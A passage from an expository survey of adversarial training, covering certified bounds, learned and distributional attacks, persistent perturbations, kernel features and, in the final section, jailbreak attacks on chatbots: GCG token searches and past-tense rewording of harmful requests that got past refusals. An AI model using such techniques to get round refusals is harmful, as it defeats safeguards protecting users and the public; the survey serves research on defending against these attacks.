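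More recent methods give up the guarantee during training and recover it afterwards with an exact or nearly exact solver. Mark Müller and colleagues (2022) run PGD, then apply IBP to a small box around the result so that the ranges start out narrow. Alessandro De Palma and colleagues (2023) minimise a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. In the small network, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the leads from PGD and IBP would give 0.225, close to the true 0.2. In general, the average is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and the right weights depend on the network and the budget.

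Both methods prove about 63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, with clean accuracy near 80%. At 8/255 they prove about 35%, with clean accuracy only slightly above 50%. Mixing the bounds has helped far more at the small budget than at the one most research uses. Interval ranges grow with the budget, and at 8/255 training still has to rely mainly on the loose bound.

### Networks that learn to attack

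PGD starts a new search for every image, although the searches have much in common. A second network could instead learn to produce each perturbation in a single evaluation. Haldar and Song analyze this approach and prove that a ReLU network can approximate their ideal attack to any accuracy, except on a small set of inputs.

The difficulty may be the size of the network required. If the attack has smoothness $\omega$ as a function of the image, and the data have intrinsic dimension $d$ (the number of independent ways in which images vary), the error scales as the network's size to the power $-\omega/d$. Halving the error therefore requires a network $2^{d/\omega}$ times as large. With $\omega = 1$, that is a factor of 4 for $d = 2$ and about a million for $d = 20$.

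The ideal attack also rests on strong assumptions. Haldar and Song assume that there are finitely many points where the gradient is zero and that these are at least one budget apart, and in their proof they check conditions that identify a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima within the budget around a single image, so it is doubtful that a gradient path ends at the best attack.

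In the experiments, the attacker and the defender each took one gradient step per round, and the attacker's learning rate was a fifth of the defender's. Results were mixed on four two-dimensional toy datasets. On two of them, training against the attack network produced a more robust classifier than PGD training, but the attack network was weaker than PGD. On a third, the attack network was about as strong as PGD, and the classifier was slightly less robust. The experiments also included two small regression datasets, but no image datasets.

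A learned attack also doesn't restart its search for every batch, as PGD does. An attack network that improves by small steps always lags behind the defender, so the two may cycle. Haldar and Song say that the solution of a zero-sum min-max problem attains a Nash equilibrium, but this needn't hold for neural networks.

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, let the attacker choose a whole distribution of perturbations for each image. The attacker maximises the average loss plus $\lambda$ times the entropy, which rewards it for spreading out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would collapse onto the single worst perturbation. With it, and with no restriction on the distribution's form, the best density is

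$$p^*(\delta) \propto \exp\big(L(\theta, x+\delta, y)/\lambda\big).$$

If $\lambda = 0.1$, a perturbation with a loss of 1.2 is about 7.4 times as likely as one with a loss of 1.0. Each model has only one such distribution, so ties for the worst perturbation no longer put a kink in the defender's objective, and small enough updates can't raise it.

In practice, Dong and colleagues restrict the form of the distribution. Each pixel's perturbation is $\epsilon\tanh(u)$, where $u$ has a normal distribution whose mean and spread the attacker adjusts by gradient ascent. Estimating the gradient takes several random samples at every step, and using $k$ samples makes the method about $k$ times slower than PGD. They therefore also train one network to output the distribution for any image.

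Against an ordinary network, samples from the learned distribution were about as strong as attacks from PGD restarts but more varied, with an average distance between them of 1.95 compared with 1.56. Training on these samples is therefore meant to improve robustness to attacks that the defender didn't train on, rather than to give a better estimate of the worst case.

### Perturbations carried across batches

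Reusing old perturbations avoids both the full search and the second network. This works because attacks on a deep network stay effective for many epochs, and it has become a standard way to strengthen one-step training. For example, FGSM-MEP starts each attack from a running combination of the perturbations from earlier epochs.

Huang, Fan and colleagues combine reuse with a separate step size for each image. They had noticed that the tenth of the CIFAR-10 images with the largest gradients was the first to show a distorted loss during a collapse, and that training only on images with small gradients made a collapse less likely. Image $i$ therefore takes a step of

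$$\alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{v_i}},$$

where $v_i$ is a running average of the squared length of its gradient, and $\gamma$ and $c$ are constants. Sensitive images take small steps, and the previous epoch's starting point lets them reach the edge of the budget anyway. When the team tried the adaptive steps with ordinary random starts, the average step was 10.8/255, longer than the usual 8/255, and no collapse occurred. The attack step already computes the gradient, so the method adds almost no cost.

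A perturbation that persists can also become stuck. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) discusses this risk for an adversary that attacks a network's weights instead of its inputs. The researchers split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into thousands of simple components and trained a second network to predict which components matter for each piece of text. Removing any combination of the components predicted not to matter should leave the output unchanged. Because there are far too many combinations to check, the adversary uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging one.

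Restarting that search for every batch would be slow, so the team keeps one set of removal strengths throughout training and updates it three times per batch. They call this efficient but "not principled", since the decomposition might trap the adversary in a local maximum and make the adversarial loss useless. They therefore evaluate the result with a new, longer attack for each batch.

| Steps of the fresh attack | Change in the model's output (KL divergence) |
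|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The persistent adversary reached 0.57 at the end of training, so the decomposition held up moderately against a fresh attack of 20 steps and not at all against one of 160 steps. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 vocabulary tokens equal probability would differ from the original by at most 10.8. The table doesn't prove that the persistent adversary was trapped, because a training attack of three steps per batch might be too weak.

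Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal here, because unused components each add a little noise, and an unconstrained attacker could keep all the noise that pushes in one direction and remove the rest. Their evaluation limits this by making the attacker use the same removal strengths for a whole batch of texts.

### Changing what the attacker may perturb

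The linear formula holds for any model that is linear in whatever the attacker perturbs. A kernel method is such a model. It maps each input $x$ to a vector of features $\varphi(x)$, often infinitely many, and computes a score $f \cdot \varphi(x)$ that is linear in them. If the attacker may add any vector of length at most $r$ to $\varphi(x)$, the worst choice points directly against $f$ and lowers the margin by $r\|f\|$. With the hinge loss, the defender's problem becomes

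$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 1 - y\,f\cdot\varphi(x) + r\|f\|)\big],$$

which has the same form as OAT and is convex in $f$. Antônio Ribeiro and colleagues developed this idea for regression in 2025, in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*. They solve the exact problem through a series of standard kernel regressions, and give conditions under which it is a relaxation of the original problem with perturbed inputs.

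The relation to input perturbations is easy to calculate for the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2s^2)$, where $s$ is a width. Moving an input by a distance $t$ moves its feature vector by

$$\sqrt{2 - 2\exp(-t^2/2s^2)}.$$

With $t = 0.5s$, this is about 0.48. A feature budget of $r = 0.485$ therefore covers every input perturbation of length up to $0.5s$, so the solution comes with a guarantee against them. However, most feature vectors within that distance correspond to no input, so the defender also prepares for impossible attacks, much as IBP's bounds include combinations of ReLU outputs that can't occur.

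Perturbing the features that feed into the final linear layer, instead of the input, is less safe in a neural network than in a kernel method, because a kernel's features are fixed and a network learns its own. If the perturbation budget stays the same, the network can multiply its features by ten and divide the final weights by ten. Its outputs don't change, but the attack now lowers the margin by only a tenth as much, even though the network is no more robust to changes in the image.

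### Word vectors in language models

Text can't be perturbed slightly the way images can, because an attacker can only swap, add or remove whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which looks for a string that makes a chatbot answer a harmful request. GCG uses the gradient to pick promising token replacements, then tests them. With the usual settings, it tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, which takes 256,000 evaluations of the model for a single request. In 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made training on such attacks feasible by reusing them, keeping a pool of strings and improving them as the model changes.

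The less compute-intensive method is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors that the model uses to represent tokens. Embeddings are continuous, so a few PGD steps work as they do on images. Zuo and colleagues used this method to improve accuracy on clean text. In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues used it to make chatbots refuse harmful requests, with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train on GCG. The models also became much more resistant to real text attacks, including GCG.

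There is no mathematical reason to expect training on perturbed token vectors to protect a network against attacks made of real text. If the budget is smaller than the distance from each token's vector to its nearest neighbour, the attacker can reach points that match no token but can't reach a different token, so the loss it finds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst loss over real text. Any protection has to come from what the network learns in general, such as a more stable tendency to refuse.

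How much protection carries over therefore varies. The film-review classifier that Raina and colleagues trained with PGD was only 2 to 6 points more accurate than the ordinary one under four word- and character-level attacks. For chatbots, *MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence. It counts a harmful request as successful if any one of several attacks works, the same rule that AutoAttack applies to images. By this measure, earlier defences, including those that train on embeddings, failed on more than 50% of requests. Training on both embedding perturbations and real adversarial text reduced the failure rate to below 20%, with about as much compute as training on embeddings alone.

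Training on real text also has gaps, because the attacker can change the text in ways that the training attack never tries. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in 2024 that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense, to ask how people used to do something, could get around refusals. With twenty attempts per request, this worked almost every time on the model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG. A past-tense request is ordinary English and isn't close to the original in any sense that a perturbation budget describes.
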